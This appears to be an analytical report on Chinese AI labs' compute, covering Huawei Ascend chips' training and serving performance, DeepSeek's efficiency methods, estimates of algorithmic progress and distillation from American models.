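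The two listed companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were much too small for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At Denain and Wu's prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that run alone would cost about $170 million to $340 million. MiniMax's entire R&D compute budget would not have covered it, and Z.ai's would have covered it only at the low end of the range. Z.ai's budget implies that the final runs for all the models it released between late 2024 and September 2025 used very roughly 10²⁵ operations in total, so no GLM model from that period can have come close to 10²⁶. Both companies have raised money since then, so they may now be able to train much larger models.

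### Compute per company

American developers have far more. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five of them were using at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
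| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is one of the more reliable ones. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia had been selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gave 1.64 million chips, close to the first result. Anthropic's figure relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity, so Epoch AI gave it a wider margin of error.

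If half of OpenAI's chips went to R&D, as half of its compute did in 2025, that would be about 870,000 H100 equivalents. Anthropic put about 60% of its compute spending into R&D that year, which would mean roughly 700,000. If OpenAI still used only a tenth of its R&D compute for final training runs, as it did in 2024, that tenth would be enough for six or seven runs of 10²⁶ operations a year with the chips it had at the end of 2025. The rest would go to experiments.

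Z.ai could have rented about 8,000 to 16,000 H100s for a year with its R&D budget, and MiniMax about 5,000 to 11,000 with its own. These budgets are from 2024 and 2025, so the companies probably had more compute by the end of 2025, but OpenAI still had far more.

Chinese companies mostly obtain their compute separately. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. The start-ups rent chips from cloud companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which develop competing models, and several are also building their own data centres. Many other companies develop models too, including Meituan, a food-delivery company that has developed a 560-billion-parameter language model. Each company has to run many of the same experiments as the others before it can train a good model.

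If half of the 2.8 million H100e went to language models and the six companies divided it equally, each would have had about 233,000 in spring 2026. OpenAI had about 103,000 at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024, so each Chinese developer would have had about as much compute as OpenAI did at some point in 2024. That would be enough for a 10²⁶ run and probably for the research behind it. The real division is surely less equal, with ByteDance and Alibaba well above the average and the start-ups below it. Half may also be too high an estimate, since Epoch AI thinks the five leading American labs together use less than half of the world's AI compute.

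If the Chinese government made the six companies pool their chips, they would have 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and less than Google DeepMind. They would no longer need to repeat one another's experiments. Pooling would help less with one huge pretraining run, because the chips are of different makes and are in different places, many outside China. It would help more with experiments and parts of reinforcement learning, which developers can spread over many smaller clusters. The companies would also have to take chips away from their own users and would lose some of the competition that has helped Chinese models improve. Many Chinese labs already publish their methods, so they get part of the benefit without pooling.

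### Training one model or keeping pace

OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports forecasts that imply OpenAI and Anthropic will each roughly quadruple their compute in 2026. OpenAI would end the year with around 7 million H100 equivalents, two and a half times what all Chinese companies combined had in the spring. Chinese chipmakers will add only about 1.1 million in 2026.

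backslashN worries that the 10²⁶ figure undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because developers with much less compute could soon train dangerous models. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, another developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. On these numbers, a Chinese company that trained a 10²⁶ model with the best methods of late 2026 would equal a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

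A developer can sometimes keep pace without a larger pretraining run. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Most of that improvement presumably came from reinforcement learning. A developer that lacks the compute to train a new base model every few months can therefore keep improving an old one for a while, though this takes a lot of inference compute.

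Chinese developers have stayed fairly close so far. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". In the same passage, he wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. If Nesov is right about that model's size, a Chinese developer would need about 15 times as much compute to match it as for a run of 10²⁶ operations, or methods good enough to make up the difference.

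## How well Chinese chips train and run large models

Chinese chips already serve DeepSeek's users on a large scale, and several Chinese companies have trained large models on them from scratch. Training is harder than serving, and the largest well-documented training run on Chinese chips took about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ that Anthropic gives as the upper limit for most of its 2026 models. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026).

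### Why large training runs are hard

In pretraining, thousands of chips have to combine their results before any of them can start the next step, so slow links leave chips idle. Mixture-of-experts models add more traffic because they choose between small sub-networks, called experts, for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so data has to travel to them and back. If the model chooses one expert much more often than the others, that expert's chip can be busy while other chips sit idle.

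Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip failed once in five years on average, an eight-chip server would have a failure about every seven months, and a cluster of 50,000 chips would have one about every 53 minutes. A single failure can halt the whole run, so developers regularly save the model's state and restart from the last copy. Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress only 40 to 75% of the time.

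DeepSeek trains in FP8, an 8-bit number format that needs half the memory of 16-bit formats and lets chips that support it calculate about twice as fast. Huawei's 910C cannot calculate in FP8, but DeepSeek could still run finished models on it by converting them to 8-bit whole numbers. Huawei's newer 950 series supports FP8 directly.

Developers program Ascend chips through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA. Software can greatly affect how fast the same hardware runs a model. In a test Epoch AI cites, an Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. The Ascend 950 series has circuits for the style of programming that CUDA uses, which should make it easier to move software over from Nvidia chips.

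Some of Huawei's chips may also perform worse than their published specifications. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many versions of the 950 with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory. They think some versions exist only for testing, but they also think Huawei sells imperfect chips as lower grades, pairing weaker logic with weaker memory.

### Huawei's clusters

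Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them closely. Epoch AI compares the largest groups of chips that each company joins with its fastest network:

| System | Chips | Sending speed per chip | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Second half of 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Shipping |
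| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | Late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 TB/s | Late 2027 |

A CloudMatrix with 384 of the 910C chips has a peak speed of about 300 H100e, compared with about 180 for an Nvidia system with 72 B200s. But the CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, while the Nvidia system fits in one. In both systems, any chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all the chips are sending at once.

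Huawei cannot do this with 8,192 chips. It puts 64 in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and connects eight groups through another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links and may have to queue. Each chip can send data into this network at the 1 TB/s shown in the table, but the data may reach a distant chip much more slowly. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the speeds between pairs of chips or between halves of the system, which outsiders would need to judge how well the system works. Nvidia could build a similar hierarchy, but its chips are fast enough to do more of the work within one rack.

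Models made of many small experts suit Huawei's design. When a developer spreads the experts over more chips, each chip holds fewer of them and needs less memory and arithmetic. The chips exchange many small messages, 96% of which are two bytes long according to Huawei, so the speed at which a chip handles messages matters more than the bandwidth of its links. The software still has to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, or congestion will cancel the benefit.

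### Models trained on Chinese chips

| Model | Developer | Chinese chips | Training done on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | DeepSeek | Ascends, number unknown | Attempted, not completed |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | About 6,000 Ascends | All stages |
| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan | More than 50,000 | Full pretraining |
| Xing 4 | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Full pretraining |
| V4 | DeepSeek | Ascends, number unknown | Some training, stage unknown |

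The best-known failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI writes that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. It cites this as an example of how hard Huawei's CANN software is to work with. Ascend chips also lacked FP8 support at the time, which may have added to the difficulty.

Huawei's own researchers were more successful. They used a simulator to compare about 10,000 model designs before choosing one with 718 billion parameters, according to Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). Their first setup ran 4,000 chips at 18.9% of peak speed. They raised this to 30.0% on 6,000 chips by handling traffic within and between servers separately, calculating while data was in transit, and moving experts between chips as demand changed. The improved system processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that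 rate, the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used for Kimi K2 would take about four months.

Huawei's 30% utilisation is at least as good as what the open models Olmo 3.1 and Apertus achieved on Nvidia chips, even though Huawei's model, unlike those two, is a mixture of experts, which is harder to train efficiently. But Huawei's team knew the hardware unusually well and had an interest in showing that it worked.

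China Telecom's results are a better guide to what customers can do. Its Xing 4 model has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The 910C multiplies large matrices quickly but is relatively slow at other steps, so the company used 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that this raised training speed by about 10%. In a test on 1,024 chips with very long texts, keeping the heaviest data traffic within each SuperPoD made training about 14.5% faster than a standard method that divides the layers into stages.

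The finished model seems competitive with other mid-sized Chinese models. *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (云, 2026) reports that it scored 96.2 on a Chinese benchmark for agents, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 96.6. Scores this high and this close together do not distinguish models well. 云 also writes that very few Chinese models with more than 100 billion parameters were pretrained entirely on Chinese chips and software.

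Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the largest of these efforts. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. That takes about 10²⁵ operations, roughly as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Quartz (2026) reports that DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, which would have taken a little over 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Meituan did not name its chips but said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham concludes that they were probably Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 GB, or something similar. At 30% utilisation, Cunningham estimates, the run would have taken about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. The 50,000 chips would then have done as much work as about 14,000 H100s at 25% utilisation. Cunningham took the 30% figure from Huawei's Pangu paper, so the estimate cannot confirm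 that Meituan matched it.

Meituan says training problems never forced it to go back to an earlier version of LongCat. It did not disclose how long the run took, how much of the chips' computing capacity it used or how often chips failed. Independent tests put LongCat near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models. LongCat is good evidence that a Chinese company can complete a large training run on Chinese chips, but weaker evidence about the cost.

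It is less clear which chips DeepSeek-V4 was trained on. Huawei acknowledged that its chips were used for part of the training but didn't say at which stage. TrendForce reported that Huawei's example training code for V4 was for fine-tuning, a much smaller job than pretraining. Reinforcement learning is also easier to move to Huawei's Ascend chips than pretraining, because most of it consists of running the model. DeepSeek could therefore have pretrained V4 entirely on Nvidia chips, and Zhipu could have done the same with the version of GLM-5.2 that it reportedly trained on Huawei chips.

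Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, a larger and stronger model than LongCat, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain, assuming 35 trillion tokens. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could repeat that pretraining in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and failures. The same number of Nvidia GB300s would need about five days. Cunningham estimates that one GB300 is equivalent to eight to ten Ascends for training, compared with about five based on the chips' specifications. The difference comes from communication, failures and the time to recover from them.

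### Why running models is easier

A company can serve users from many separate copies of a model, so a failure in one copy does not stop the others. Each copy needs far fewer chips than a training run. A compressed version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fits on a single server with eight Ascend chips, according to vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4 Flash*.

Huawei's chips should also be at less of a disadvantage in decode, when a model generates its answer, than in prefill, when it processes the prompt. Prefill takes mostly arithmetic, while decode depends mostly on memory speed. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as much arithmetic as Huawei's 950DT but has only twice the memory bandwidth. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill and saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which is better at decode.

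DeepSeek's own data fit this explanation. On December 1, 2026, the company released the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascends and said the system already handled large-scale user traffic (叶, 2026, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*). In DeepSeek's comparison with an unnamed rival chip, the 950DT reached 33% of the rival's speed in prefill and 42% in decode (中财网, 2026, *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速*). The rival is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's code lists Nvidia chips of that design among its requirements (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*).

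Users would find the service fast. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, even though prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, and each user then received 138 tokens a second. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of the input in earlier requests and could reuse the stored results. This explains much of the quick start. Each chip processed 26,000 new tokens a second, or 930,000 including the stored ones, so a company's total token count is a poor guide to how many chips it needs.

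Huawei's chips fall further behind Nvidia's as they serve more users at once. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* reports a gap of 7% with eight simultaneous users and 64% with 256. With more users, a chip does more arithmetic each time it reads the model's parameters, so Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic matters more. The 64% gap is more relevant to a busy commercial service.

DeepSeek calculated that, at its off-peak prices, a 950DT brings in 117.9 yuan an hour and its Nvidia rival brings in 318.1. 大G看科技 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* that these figures assume 80% load and come from two hours of observation on one type of machine. To be the better buy, the 950DT would have to cost less than about 37% as much as its rival to own and run. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, it costs half as much as a B300, so a Chinese company free to choose would probably still prefer Nvidia.

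Most Chinese companies don't have that choice, and a 950DT looks well worth buying if the alternative is no chip. At about seven yuan to the dollar, a $20,000 chip would earn back its price in roughly 50 days of constant use. This estimate excludes the cost of servers, networks, electricity and research, and assumes that DeepSeek can find enough users. In April, supply was a more immediate problem than finding users. DeepSeek warned that V4's capacity would be limited until the second half of the year, when it expected Ascend 950s, the South China Morning Post reported. It also expected to cut V4-Pro's price as Huawei made more of the chips, according to Fortune (2026).

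DeepSeek has done much of the software work itself. On September 30 it released Ascend versions of several of its basic tools, and in October it released DeepInfer, the framework it uses to serve models on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. 赵 reports that DeepSeek's attention code now reaches 98.5% of the Ascend's available arithmetic speed in prefill, although that figure covers only this operation, not the whole model. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. Epoch AI, however, considers CANN years behind. These views may differ because DeepSeek has filled the gaps that matter for its own models, which helps developers with similar designs more than others.

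### DeepSeek's hardware plans

A transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's private answers to investors appeared online in July 2026. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to Cunningham, Bloomberg then reported that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. This suggests the transcript was real, but does not confirm every number in it.

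The four-to-one ratio is plausible for inference. Cunningham's model gives about three to one against the GB300, and DeepSeek's December figures give 2.7 to one against its unnamed rival. The number of chips is harder to check. Depending on the type, 16,000 Ascends equal 8,000 to 13,000 H100s. Running nothing else at 25% utilisation, they could pretrain another model of V4-Pro's size in one to two months, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take at least a year.

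The Straits Times reported a plan to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which would be a tenfold increase. It would give DeepSeek about 80,000 H100e, as much as Huawei's Horinger site and enough for a 10²⁶ run in about two months at the same utilisation. DeepSeek's December data make the figure more believable, because they show that the company already uses this chip to serve paying customers. But the data cover the performance of single chips and don't show how many DeepSeek has. The order is so large compared with Huawei's output that DeepSeek may have to wait for much of it.

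DeepSeek may soon try again to train on Huawei's hardware. 赵 reports that, according to several sources, it will use the next generation of Ascend chips for its next major model. Alibaba's Qwen team is already training its next model on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip company, according to a November headline on the site that carries 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). Either run would test the chips harder than LongCat did if the developer aims for the frontier. DeepSeek could not start its run at full scale until Huawei ships the new chips in large numbers.

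## How far efficient methods and distillation replace chips

The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about sixfold a year as methods improve, according to a central but very uncertain estimate. This helps Chinese labs match older American models with fewer chips, but American labs can use most of the same methods on more chips. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers more than leaders. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, but that would still not make up for having a tenth as much compute.

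### Using only part of the model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but, as a mixture of experts, uses only 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. By the usual rule, that took

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

If every token had used all the parameters, it would have taken

6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations

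That is 33 times as many. For a 90-day run at 25% utilisation, it is the difference between about 5,000 H100-equivalents and 165,000.

The true saving is smaller, because a model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would be better than V4-Pro. A much smaller model that used all its parameters could probably match V4-Pro. Still, leaving more of a model inactive does seem to make better use of compute. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), sparser models reached a lower loss at all five compute budgets tested.

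A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic a model needs but not the memory capacity, because the chips still have to hold every expert. Even at 4 bits each, 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 GB, as much as the memory of ten H800s. The design therefore helps less with China's worst shortage, which is of high-bandwidth memory.

The experts also have to exchange data across chips. DeepSeek reduces the delay by dividing them into small groups, so that a chip can calculate for one group while data for the next is being transferred. It reports that this overlap made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

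### Storing less about earlier text

A language model stores numbers for each token it has processed so that it can use them when processing later tokens. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and takes up fast memory. The attention step also has to search the cache for every new token, so long texts take a lot of compute.

DeepSeek has repeatedly shrunk the cache. V3 compressed the numbers for each token into a shorter list. V4 merges the entries for several neighbouring tokens into one. Some of its layers use the most relevant merged entries, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and use all the merged entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, and 10% of the cache, even though it has more active parameters.

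DeepSeek's next model, V4.1-Flash, lets several layers share one cache. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it permanently keeps only 890 bytes per token in fast memory, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. A million tokens for a single user therefore take 0.9 GB, compared with about 390 GB for the first model, or nearly five H800s' worth of memory.

V4.1-Flash also uses less compute to process prompts. Most prompt tokens pass through only the first half of its layers, so it uses 8 billion parameters for each prompt token and 16 billion for each token it generates. These savings matter most for long documents and for AI agents, which repeatedly process a growing record of their work. They matter little for short questions, where attention is a small part of the compute.

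Other Chinese labs use similar methods. Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, and Moonshot has built its own form of attention that needs less compute, according to Chan.

### Calculating with smaller numbers

DeepSeek trains with 8-bit arithmetic, which saves memory and time. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values, so very large and very small numbers get lost.

DeepSeek-V3 avoided most of the damage from low precision by giving each small block of numbers its own scale. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes blocks of either 128 numbers or 128 by 128 numbers. V3 did most of its large matrix multiplications in 8 bits but kept more sensitive steps, including attention and the choice of experts, at higher precision. It also moved running totals into 32-bit form at regular intervals to keep rounding errors from building up.

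Developers are now moving to 4 bits. V4 stores most of its experts this way, which again halves the memory they need but does not speed up the arithmetic on current chips. DeepSeek expects future hardware to make that arithmetic about a third more efficient. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run with 4-bit whole numbers, and Alibaba has promoted 4-bit versions of Qwen. Chan notes that some research has found that extremely low precision reduces quality, and that American labs and chipmakers are pursuing 4-bit formats too.

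### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

V3 became famous for its price. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million, and many people took this as the cost of developing a leading AI model. It was an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training run:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
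| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said this figure left out earlier research and experiments. If the final run took 10 to 23% of the research compute, as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the total would have been roughly $25 million to $55 million, still cheap by American standards. The later training cost little partly because V3 learned reasoning from one of DeepSeek's own R1 models, which also took compute to develop.

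V3 followed the ordinary relationship between model size, data and compute. Standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. V3 needed relatively little compute mainly because it used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Its pretraining achieved about 35% of the H800's peak 16-bit throughput, a somewhat higher utilisation than that of Olmo 3.1 and Apertus. Its 8-bit arithmetic and careful engineering therefore helped, but probably much less than the small number of active parameters.

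DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, made the low cost seem even more impressive. On some benchmarks it came close to OpenAI's o1, released a few months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. But DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach worked, while OpenAI had to find that out for itself.

Chinese labs have since used better methods to train bigger models as well as models that need less compute. V4-Pro took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3. V4.1-Flash took only about 1.3 times as much as V3, less than half as much as V4-Pro, yet DeepSeek found that the V4.1-Flash base model was about as good as V4-Pro's. DeepSeek released the two models about five months apart. Cutting compute by more than half in that time would be a very fast rate of improvement if it continued,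 but this is one comparison by the company that made both models.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes to reach an old result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a faster rate for language models, about threefold a year. It estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows only 1.3-fold a year. Export controls keep much of that hardware improvement from China, but methods are harder to keep secret.

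Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of sixfold a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model's score improves with extra compute, and b measures the quality of its methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family had the same training recipe but used different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

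The estimate of a sixfold yearly reduction in compute is very uncertain, with a range from no reduction to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, since the newest of the three Llama families suggests a rate of 20-fold a year and the older two only four- or fivefold. Ho and colleagues also had too little data to test whether progress is faster for large training runs than for small ones. They left out distilled models, so the sixfold rate should mostly reflect other improvements.

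More recent evidence also suggests that methods matter a great deal. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. For example, in Kaplan's data, as reported by Radar Digital, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 in pretraining but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. The difference was due to reinforcement learning, though the two scores came from different test settings.

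Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because labs use most of their research compute to find and test better methods.

### Who gains more from better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling training costs. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer get more from the compute it already has. If a lab with 100,000 chips and a lab with 10,000 both become six times as efficient, the smaller lab can train models it could not train before. But the larger lab still has ten times as much effective compute and will usually reach new capabilities first.

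The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the delay. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would score about 0.39 points lower with the same methods. Leading models gain about 0.55 points a year, so the smaller lab would be about eight months behind if its compute grew as fast as the leader's. If its compute did not grow at all, it would need almost 16 months of better methods to reach the leader's current level, and the leader would have improved further by then. These figures depend on the uncertain value of k, but they show how a tenfold shortage of chips could cause a delay of only months.

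Several things, including the type of task, could make the delay longer or shorter. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders lose their advantage in tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits was already more than 99% accurate in the early 2000s, so a more expensive system would add almost nothing. In direct competition, though, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot.

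Some methods also work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts might be only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Such effects favour the lab with more compute. They may matter less between Chinese and American labs than between a large company and a university, because the largest Chinese runs already use around 10²⁵ operations.

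Access to other labs' research also matters. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that leading American developers were publishing much less than before. OpenAI described how it designed and trained GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about how it did so for GPT-4. DeepSeek still publishes detailed reports and much of its code, so American labs can use its discoveries more easily than it can use theirs.

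Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute can discover new methods faster than the leaders. Scarcity may push them to take risks that a richer lab would avoid, and DeepSeek has made important discoveries. But testing a method at scale takes chips, and richer labs can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Modern language models build on the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, which were developed by Google and OpenAI, labs that had plenty of compute.

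Copying a discovery is easier than making one. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1's release, sometimes with several times less compute. But a follower still must work out which details matter and then complete its own training run, which might take three months. Z.ai and MiniMax spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not spared them most of the cost of research.

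Parrack argues that AI could soon increase the leaders' advantage by doing more of the research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects this to speed up algorithmic progress even if training runs do not grow much.

### What distillation can transfer

In the original form of distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. DeepSeek did something similar for V4. It trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match them on text that the single model had written.

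A company that uses a competitor's model over the internet usually sees only the finished text. It can still collect many answers, including worked solutions, and train its own model to produce similar ones. American companies complain about this practice, which most people also call distillation. In effect, the company benefits from compute its competitor has already used.

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show how much a smaller model can learn this way. It used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

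| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

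The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 nearly matched it on MATH but was more than 20 points behind on GPQA and AIME. A small model can learn to solve familiar kinds of problems, but it has trouble acquiring R1's broader knowledge and its skill at the hardest questions. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several for GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more for MATH, so a single benchmark can greatly overstate the benefit of distillation.

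Broader comparisons suggest that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one of its methods, so it probably accounts for only part of that sixfold reduction. OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

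Distillation also leaves much of the work to the lab that uses it. Training a model to reason well across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, and the lab has to build the practice tasks and supply the chips for that. The lab also cannot learn a more efficient model design, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention, from another model's answers.

### How much Chinese labs depend on it

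Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. According to Chan, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them. The companies making these reports are competitors with a commercial interest, but they can see activity on their own systems that outsiders cannot.

Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. But 100 billion tokens is less than 1% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. Distillation on this scale could greatly improve the later stages of training, but not replace pretraining.

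DeepSeek's reports give different reasons for its progress. The V3 report describes distillation from DeepSeek's own R1 models. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek says it used no new methods after pretraining and improved the model at that stage by automatically producing more and better practice tasks. This does not rule out distillation, because a stronger model's answers could also help a lab create such tasks. Chan accepts that the distillation campaigns are serious but thinks they do not fully explain China's progress, since Chinese labs have also published real innovations that American researchers recognise.

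American companies tried to make distillation harder in 2026. By April they were sharing information about suspected campaigns, Chan told Congress. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that American companies and the US government were clamping down hard on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. American labs can also keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers. For example, outsiders could not distil the stronger model that Anthropic was testing internally in November.

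Distillation would be hard to block completely because it takes so little data. If an answer averages 5,000 tokens, 4 billion tokens is 800,000 answers. Two thousand accounts could collect that many in 20 days if each asked 20 questions a day, which might look like normal use. Sharing information should help companies spot such a network when it uses several of their models, but they also have to avoid blocking real customers.

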